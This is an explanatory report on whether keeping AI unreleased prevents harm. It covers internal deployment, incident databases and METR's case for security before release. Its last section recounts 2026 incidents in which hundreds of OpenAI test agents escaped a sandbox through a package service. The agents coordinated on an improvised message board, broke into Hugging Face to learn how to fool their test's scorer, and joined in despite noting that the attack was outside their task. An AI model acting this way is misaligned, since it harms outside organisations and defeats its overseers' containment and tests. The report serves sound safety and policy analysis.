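# Does keeping AI in the laboratory prevent harm to society? Development risk and deployment harm

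## Building, testing, using and releasing an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually exists for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, its developer trains it, tests it and often uses it in its own business. Many people hold that a system does little harm before its release because harm comes from particular applications, such as screening job candidates or answering patients. On that view, keeping the system in the laboratory keeps society safe. Others answer that an unreleased system can already affect people outside the laboratory, for instance if someone steals a copy or a test reaches a computer it should not have. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because these are the ones developers sometimes hold back.

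### From training to application

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose system into six steps that overlap in practice: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. This section uses a slightly different division, based on who can use the model at each point and what it can act on.

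To train a model, developers and data workers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These learned strengths, called the model weights, make up the trained model. They are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. At this point only the developer's staff and contractors can use the model, and it interacts with little beyond its training data, its practice tasks and the machines that run it. Developers have more contact with the outside world. Anthropic,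 which makes the Claude models, runs a crawler that gathers data from public websites, and it engages crowd workers to rate its models' answers and to try to provoke bad ones.

Testing begins before training ends. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, the model this section follows from here on. Staff tested several snapshots from different points in training. One version was "helpful-only", meaning it lacked safeguards, the filters, monitoring and other measures that developers add around a model to stop harmful use or behaviour. Well before release, Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Many tests give the model tools and run it as an agent, an AI model that carries out a task by taking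 many actions on a computer with little human direction. The usual precaution is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from having any outside effect, though how well this works depends on how well the sandbox is built.

Internal deployment means using a system for real work only inside the organisation that built it. The system can have access to much of what employees can access, including code, internal documents and sometimes the machines that train the next model. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic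 then used the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models.

Limited release gives a system to selected outside organisations but not to the public. Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers as well as defenders can use this ability, and Anthropic offered the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. After this limited release, the model could work on other organisations' software.

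Public release makes a system available to anyone, as a service or as a file to download. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went to everybody, with filters that hand most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model; the filters step in, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to existing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. The same model was therefore in public and limited release at once, with only the safeguards and the customers differing. A developer also keeps control of a service after release, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both products after a US government directive. Developers lose that control over a downloaded file. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which companies, academics and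 civil society groups drew up, warns that developers who release weights cannot in effect shut down the systems that others build with them.

Application comes last, and a different company often carries it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A business may then build its own customer-service assistant on top. At this stage the model can affect any decision the business uses it for, including decisions about people who don't use it themselves. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software read their application.

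### Development risk and deployment harm

Development risk is the chance that building, testing or internally using an AI system causes harm before its release, or without any release. Deployment harm is harm that occurs once a developer has released a system and people outside use it, or others use it on them. The wording has a trap in it. Engineers call any real use of a system "deployment", so internal deployment, despite its name, falls under development risk. (In product liability law "development risk" means something else again: a defect that nobody could have discovered when the producer sold the product.)

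*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways in which an advanced model may do harm before public release: insiders misuse it, outsiders steal it, or the system takes harmful actions by itself. The natural remedy is confinement, which means keeping a system, its copies and its actions inside the developer's or tester's own premises and computers. Confinement requires more than withholding release. A developer that has released nothing has still lost confinement if someone steals the weights, or if an agent under test sends commands to someone else's server. The common view tends to equate "unreleased" with "confined", and much of its appeal depends on the two being the same.

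### Internal deployment, the disputed case

People who think harm begins with use and people who think it begins with release can agree about most of a model's life. They disagree about internal deployment, when a system is in full use but has not been released.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition and add that internal deployment differs from development because the system already functions, performs tasks and produces value. They note that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, while an internal research system may read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. The internal system often has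 fewer safeguards, and some employees can rewrite its standing instructions. According to Kwon and Casper, developers accept this because the company controls the environment and the users are employees, whereas a public service has anonymous users. These conditions protect against misuse by strangers, but much less against errors by the system itself, which can do more damage because it has more access.

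Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, and that a company may never release a system it uses internally. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems don't generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that released products do, so most public knowledge of internal deployment comes from what developers choose to disclose, such as the Mythos Preview system card.

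The definition of "internal deployment" is disputed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that defining it by the developer's exclusive access leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company and are also sold outside it. Under that definition, a model stops being an internal deployment on the day of its release, even if the same engineers keep using it for the same job. Charnock and colleagues therefore count any model that performs "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. Their definition seems better for deciding what a regulator ought to see. The exclusive definition is more useful for asking whether withholding release protects society, because it picks out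 exactly the systems that a developer has withheld.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, because some of its provisions apply to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, while others exempt scientific research and testing before a product reaches the market. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment.

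### Where a harm starts, where it lands and where to stop it

People who argue over whether AI harm comes from "development" or from "deployment" are often answering different questions. One may be asking which stage introduces the cause of a harm, and another may be asking during which stage someone is hurt. A lawmaker mostly wants to know at which stage the harm is easiest to prevent. The answers can differ even for a single harm.

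Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a man hiring laboratory technicians who builds a tool to predict from a résumé how suitable a candidate is. He trains it on past résumés and the ratings that people gave those candidates. The tool rates women as suitable much less often than men. He collects many more women's résumés and retrains it, but nothing changes. His colleague has a model for detecting heart attacks that misses more cases in women, and it improves when she adds more data on women. More data helped her because her original dataset included too few women. It didn't help him because the human ratings were biased against women, and the new ratings came from the same source and had the same bias.

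Suresh and Guttag describe the process as a chain of functions. The employer wants to know a candidate's real suitability, *Y*, and uses a rating, *Y′*, in its place; the function *t* maps *Y* to *Y′*. Similarly, *r* maps the candidate's real qualities, *X*, to the résumé, *X′*. Sampling, *s*, determines which people enter the data. Training produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*, and a last function, *h*, combines that prediction with everything else in the situation to produce a decision. Collecting more résumés didn't fix the problem because it changes *s*, and the fault is in *t*.

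They call this measurement bias, one of seven sources of harm that they place along the life of a machine-learning system.

| Source of harm | Where it enters | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself, before anyone collects data | Models of word meaning tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | Choosing whom or what to sample | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
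| Measurement bias | Choosing what to record as a stand-in | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | Fitting one model to groups that differ | A general tool takes a local rapper's lyrics, in Chicago tweets, for aggression |
| Learning bias | Choosing what training should favour | Making a model more compact can worsen its results on under-represented groups |
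| Evaluation bias | Choosing the test data | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so testing missed poor results for them |
| Deployment bias | Using the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Six of the seven enter before anyone uses the system. The hiring tool's slant, for example, came in with the ratings during development, but it harms candidates only when an employer turns them down because of the tool. If the builder sells the tool to other employers, the applicants they reject because of it suffer deployment harm with a cause in development. Keeping the tool in the laboratory would prevent that harm.

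Suresh and Guttag's builder, however, is hiring for his own workplace. If he uses the tool there, he turns women away without having released anything, which makes this a case of internal deployment. The women suffer the same injury, from the same cause, as they would if he released the tool and another employer used it.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. One of their design factors is giving responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the slanted ratings that is probably the builder, who can look for a better measure of good work once, before training. An employer who buys the finished tool may never see the ratings. The employer can compare how often the tool rejects men and women, or have a person check each rejection, but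 every buyer would have to repeat that work. Curl and Rozenshtein also observe that rules applied further upstream are blunter. A restriction on the chips or the general-purpose model behind the tool would burden thousands of harmless uses in order to reach this one.

The easiest stage at which to fix a harm depends on its cause. Suppose the ratings were sound, but an employer began using the technician score to set salaries. This is deployment bias, which arises in *h*. The builder may have no way of knowing about it, but the employer can fix it simply by no longer using the score for salaries. The stages can also form a loop, because decisions based on a model change the world that later data come from. If the tool's scores determine who gets hired, later records of good technicians will contain mostly people who scored well.

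All seven sources in the framework lead to "downstream" harm, which reaches people through a system's use. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise survey only harms from using AI, not from creating it. Neither work was meant to cover cases where an agent under test breaks into a real company's computers. In such cases, the cause and the injury both occur during testing, before there is an application to regulate, and whoever built the sandbox can most easily prevent the harm.

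## The argument that most harm comes from applications

The people who make this argument are mostly addressing lawmakers. They want governments to regulate what companies and individuals do with AI, and to leave the building of it alone. Their reasoning also underlies the wider belief that an unreleased system is a safe one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model has no use of its own, and its maker cannot control what other people do with it.
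2. Harm happens when somebody puts a model to a particular use, and the right precautions depend on that use.
3. Courts and regulators already deal with harm in each field, whatever tool someone used to cause it.
4. Rules on building models slow research and burden small developers most, and they do not directly protect anyone.
5. Governments should therefore regulate applications, not development.

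A reader can accept all five steps and still not know whether an unreleased system is safe. That conclusion needs one more premise:

6. A model that has no application yet does little to anyone outside the laboratory.

### The advocates

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made an early version of this argument in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM, after setting out part of it in a 2017 newspaper article. He proposed regulating AI applications in fields such as transport, medicine, politics and entertainment, but not AI research. He reasoned that every country was doing the research, so a country that restricted its own would fall behind. He thought existing agencies could write the rules for each field. For example, if a driverless car crashed, the owner would be responsible at first, and the manufacturer would share responsibility if a defect contributed.

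Four of Etzioni's five guidelines concern systems in use. An AI must obey the laws that bind its operator, disclose that it isn't human, protect confidential information and not add to existing bias. The fifth bans AI weapons, including cyberweapons. Etzioni calls these the worst case, and here he would prohibit development as well as use. That exception was probably easy to apply when a weapon was a separate product, but it is harder to apply to a general model like Mythos Preview, which can write ordinary software and also break into it.

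Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, makes the claim about general tools most clearly, in response to SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, that would have placed safety duties on the developers of large models. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, because the makers of these tools cannot ensure that nobody uses them for harm. If the law holds them liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with large legal teams will make such tools. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the riskiest uses instead, such as those in medicine, criminal justice and essential infrastructure. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, likewise objects that the bill could have made a developer liable if a stranger used its model to cause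 $500 million in damage.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues from the history of technology law. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. American law put no duties on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data over the internet, but held websites and their users accountable. Fraud committed with AI is already illegal, so Perault would spend money on training prosecutors before passing new laws about models. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which he expects development rules to hurt most. This financial interest is a good reason to seek independent evidence on the costs of those rules, but it does not affect whether the hammer comparison is sound.

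Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, when people and institutions change how they work. Each moves at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals using such products to create simple apps as an example of early adoption.

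On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually has too little information about the situation to judge a request. A model asked for a persuasive email, for instance, has no way to distinguish a shop from a fraudster. Access to the user's personal data would help, but it would also create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to behave well has reduced some harm, but they think the main defences have to be elsewhere. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, places those defences at the point of application. On accidents, it reports their view that companies can have good commercial reasons to be safe when everyone can see who caused a harm and who must pay, as in aviation and self-driving cars, and that these reasons are weaker when responsibility is unclear, as in social media.

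In September 2025 the two authors published a companion, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and they told readers who had come to agree because of that disappointment that they might have misunderstood the essay. Their thesis is mostly about how a technology spreads, so it doesn't depend on any one model falling short, and rapid progress in the laboratories does not by itself refute it.

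Slow adoption gives hospitals, courts and banks time to adjust, but it only slows the harms that depend on adoption. A developer that uses its newest model on its own code the week training ends doesn't have to wait for wider adoption, and neither would a thief who copied the model.

Etzioni, Howard and Perault assume without argument that a model without an application does little to outsiders. That is true of the hammer and the protocol in their comparisons, since a hammer does nothing in the factory and a protocol does nothing until somebody runs software that uses it. But an AI agent can act on other people's computers while its maker is still testing it, so anyone who applies these comparisons to agents has to justify doing so.

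### What the records count

The best-known public records of AI risks and incidents list most of them as occurring after deployment. But the records count very different things, and one of them doesn't count events.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks already listed in papers and reports, and records who or what causes each risk, whether they do so on purpose, and when it occurs. "Pre-deployment" risks occur before the AI is deployed, and "post-deployment" risks occur after the model "has been trained and deployed". In the latest breakdown, which covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents, 62% are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment, and 25% have no clear time. Of the risks with a clear time, about five in six come after deployment. With the additions described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the collection now has more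 than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

These percentages are shares of written descriptions of risks, so a risk that many authors mention gets many entries, regardless of how likely it is. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. A risk described as training a chatbot on toxic text can therefore fall under pre-deployment, while one described as the chatbot showing toxic text to a child falls under post-deployment, though both descriptions may refer to the same injury. According to an update report from the MIT AI Risk Repository (2025), risks that span both stages go into the unclear group, and one person codes each new batch.

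The word "deployed" is ambiguous here as well. A coder could reasonably classify harm from internal deployment as post-deployment, even though the public has never had access to the system. The 62% therefore can't be treated as the share of risk that withholding release would remove.

The AI Incident Database does collect real events, from reports that members of the public and specialists submit. It defines its subject as harms and near harms "realized in the real world by the deployment of artificial intelligence systems", so deployment is part of the definition. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1828. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July. The largest groups were:

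| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |

Nearly all of this harm clearly comes from deployment. Examples include scammers using cloned voices to ask parents for money, lawyers' briefs citing invented court cases, and a robotaxi being swept into a waterway. Another group contains 11 incidents involving AI agents and cybersecurity. In one of them, advice from an internal agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it.

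The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's incidents into the repository's categories. An earlier version classified 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, and a later one classified no more than a few percent that way in any year. The Initiative warns that the sample is biased because the database depends on voluntary reports.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader definition that includes harm during development. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor uses language models to select events from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Its total fell from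 about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 17,048 a few days later. The total is not a count of injuries, because many entries are warnings. For example, the monitor recorded a hazard when the head of the Australian bank ANZ said that AI might cause large job cuts.

### Events that the records miss

A harm enters an incident database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. Fake adverts and robotaxi crashes easily meet these conditions because strangers see them. When something goes wrong inside a developer, the witnesses are employees, and the company usually decides whether to publish. The OECD's broader definition doesn't solve this, because a monitor built on news articles can include a private event only after a journalist learns of it. The OECD's entry for OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test and into another company's systems appeared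 after the case became public.

Atherton describes how strongly a record depends on where people look. Reports about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo because he had searched its newspapers, not because it had suddenly become a centre of AI harm. Outsiders cannot search a private laboratory's internal messages in the same way.

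Nobody knows what share of harms becomes public, but an example with invented rates shows how much unequal reporting could distort the record. Suppose that one in five harms from released systems becomes public, but only one in a hundred from unreleased systems. A record of 98 harms after release and 2 before it would then reflect 490 actual harms after release and 200 before. The true share before release would be 29%, not 2%. If both kinds became public at the same rate, the true share would be 2%, as in the record.

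This gives the other side only limited support, because people outside the laboratory can witness the harms they suffer. A company whose servers go down, for example, will usually notice. Silence is more likely about near misses, which hurt nobody, and about harms the victim can't trace, such as an attack by someone using a stolen model. A regulator would most want to learn from those cases. Still, having a reason to expect missing entries doesn't establish how many are missing.

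### Frequency, severity and prevention

Even a complete list of events would not settle which stage is more dangerous, because it would treat a fake advert and a catastrophe as one entry each. Take some invented figures. Suppose released systems cause 10,000 small harms a year, each with a cost of 1. Suppose unreleased systems bring a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single accident with a cost of 50 million. The expected cost per year is the number of harms, or the chance of one, multiplied by the cost:

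- released systems: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000
- unreleased systems: 1/1,000 × 50,000,000 = 50,000

The rare accident causes five times as much harm on average, but in almost every year the record would list 10,000 harms from released systems and none from unreleased ones.

The comparison depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which incident counts cannot establish. At 1 in 5,000, the expected harm from an accident would equal that from applications. At 1 in 10,000, it would fall to 5,000, and a government would do better to concentrate on applications. Ten years without an accident would barely favour either side, because the probability of such a decade is 99.0% if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and 99.9% if it is 1 in 10,000. To rule out a chance above 1 in 5,000 with the usual 95% confidence, an observer would need about 15,000 years without an accident, with the technology staying the same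 throughout. Incident counts also cannot show the size of a loss that has never happened. Near misses, tests of what models can do and studies of laboratory security are better sources for both the chance and the size of an accident, though none gives a precise answer.

The records are also weak evidence of how severe the harms were. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers read the same reports of 10 incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, and incomplete reports probably explain some of the disagreement. But if two experts agree so little about how bad the same event was, adding up severity across a whole database won't give a reliable total.

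The advocates' inference has another gap, because harm is not always best prevented where it occurs. The slanted hiring tool described earlier hurts applicants when an employer uses it, but its builder is best placed to fix it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out a similar case for acting on models themselves, on the grounds that measures at training and release can reduce later misuse and that some harmful outputs may be easiest to stop while the developer is still making the model. Critics reply that acting on models is infeasible and ineffective, and that it damages innovation and science.

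Perault's preferred remedy, punishing whoever misuses the tool, works mainly by deterrence. It suits fraud, where there is a fraudster to catch and a victim to compensate, but is less suited to losses far larger than the person or company responsible could pay. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt them, a bigger one adds nothing to the deterrent. Preventing such harms requires acting before the injury, and sometimes before the application exists.

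### METR's comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, challenged the idea that unreleased models are harmless. It criticised AI companies' safety policies for concentrating on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this approach to crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards. Such testing makes sense when the main danger is to customers, because they aren't exposed to the product until it is released.

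According to METR, merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger the public. Outsiders may steal it. Employees may misuse it, and testing it after they have started using it does not prevent this. The model may also pursue unintended goals, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. METR therefore compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

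METR argues that a developer can end misuse through a public service by closing it, and can end harm from internal use by stopping that use. Once the developer has trained a model, however, someone may steal its weights even if nobody ever runs the model again. This contradicts the premise that a model with no application does little harm to outsiders, at least where the weights are valuable and poorly guarded.

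The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* takes the biological comparison further. Developers may build a dangerous model on purpose to study it, much as virologists do "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus new abilities. Or they may discover that a model is dangerous only when they test it. In both cases they would probably decide not to release the model, but it would already be in the laboratory. The Centre wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. METR asks only for earlier tests, better security and monitoring inside the company, and disclosure of dangerous abilities, with protection for whistleblowers.

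The comparison with pathogens supports the point most important to METR's argument, that a laboratory may have to secure something it never intends to sell. It is less useful for deciding how strong the security should be. Biologists know which pathogens are dangerous largely because people have fallen ill from them, and there is no comparable history for AI models. An escaped virus can spread by itself, whereas a thief with stolen model weights still needs expensive computers and a purpose. But weights, unlike a virus, can be sent over the internet, and they can be copied without the owner noticing.

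METR agrees that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as strangers using a public service for cybercrime. It also accepts that the product comparison would hold if most AI risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. Its main disagreement with the advocates of application rules is therefore a factual one about how much of the total risk arises before release, which the incident records can't show.

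### The advocates' answer

Those who would regulate applications reply that the dangers METR describes are speculative, while the harms recorded in the databases are happening now. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI is incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced systems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives some support to the case for regulating applications. It finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and that many harms involve systems built for a single purpose, which a government would miss if it watched only the largest models.

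Anyone can also get the answer they want from the calculation about rare accidents by inventing a large enough loss, so the advocates are right to ask for evidence that such a loss could occur. But fewer harms are speculative now than when most of them wrote. In the summer of 2026, agents under test broke into real companies' systems, so harm to outsiders before release is now documented. No unreleased model has caused a catastrophe, and that risk remains speculative. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against the present harms of AI. A break-in during a test seems to be one of those harms.

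The second part of the reply is about the side effects of regulation. Howard expects researchers who fear breaking a rule by accident to avoid promising work. He adds that fewer people would publish their models, which would make it harder for outside experts to find faults and concentrate control in a few large companies. METR's proposals would disrupt less than a ban or a licence, since they apply to highly capable models and leave most research alone. But they conflict with open publication. A developer that plans to release its weights as a free download can guard them until then, but guarding them afterwards has little point, so Howard's objection is serious for these developers.

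The remaining difficulty is defining what the law should cover. Etzioni points out that "AI" once meant chess-playing machines and now includes parts of cars, medical devices and social media. California's bill had a related problem. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, urged legislators to regulate the systems people use rather than the models inside them. He then learned from a state legislative committee that the bill's definition had been meant to cover systems, and that an error had changed its scope.

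*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to cover general models with one set of rules. Systems that screen tenants, score borrowers or rank job applicants do similar work and raise similar worries about fairness, so the same rules can cover them. A general model may write children's stories in one place and legal documents in another. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power behind it, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. The paper recommends regulating uses and their effects, and adds that tests of a model's general abilities often predict its behaviour in a real task badly. This also counts against METR's position, because running such a test earlier will not make it predict better.

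In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that product rules do not cover models a company uses only internally, and that policy should instead target the companies that build AI and what goes into building it. Leicht opposes heavy regulation and accepts that this approach would fail to prevent some avoidable scams and job losses.

The objection about definitions is much weaker for internal deployment than for models in general. A developer that has a model write code, choose experiments or manage its servers has given it a particular use, in a setting the developer knows well. A government that prefers to regulate uses could regulate that one without deciding how large a model must be to count as dangerous. Such a rule would not protect the weights of an unused model from theft.

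## When laboratory tests reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations, although nobody had asked them to. Developers test models partly to find out whether they are safe to release, and people who would regulate only applications assume that the testing itself does no harm.

### Why tests run without safeguards

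Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how well it can hack, because that determines which safeguards the product needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". ExploitGym, the test that led to OpenAI's incident, has 898 tasks of this kind, in each of which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw.

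Filters in a released product block much of this work, so a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without them to estimate the most a model can do, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That estimate is useful because filters can fail, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters.

Developers differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. OpenAI also left out the standing instructions telling its products to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Without these safeguards, the sandbox is the main protection for outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that such testing is "safe only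 if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

The problem started in training two months earlier. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal service that supplied approved packages. On 8 May an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing file, left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an improvised message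 board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

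Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, through a previously unknown flaw, and they had a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online, and shared them with the others. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. In less than 13 hours, agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

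Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, though it didn't know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and an alert about its internal systems prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

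The best evidence of the scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

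The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took full control of at least one server. They obtained a limited amount of internal data and credentials for several internal systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

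Wijk and his colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and not to get the test's solutions, as that first statement had said. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

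Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers get. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around a task's intended rules, which would have strengthened that habit.

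Some agents read the board, described the activity in their reasoning as unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Many of them had noted that the attack was outside their task.

### What the outside investigators could see

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's response or the events in training in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

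They couldn't run the research model that had led the attack, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The records were too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

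The counts of agents and messages are probably close to right. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Their account of why agents joined is less certain, because it depends more on the model's summaries. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

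### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January.

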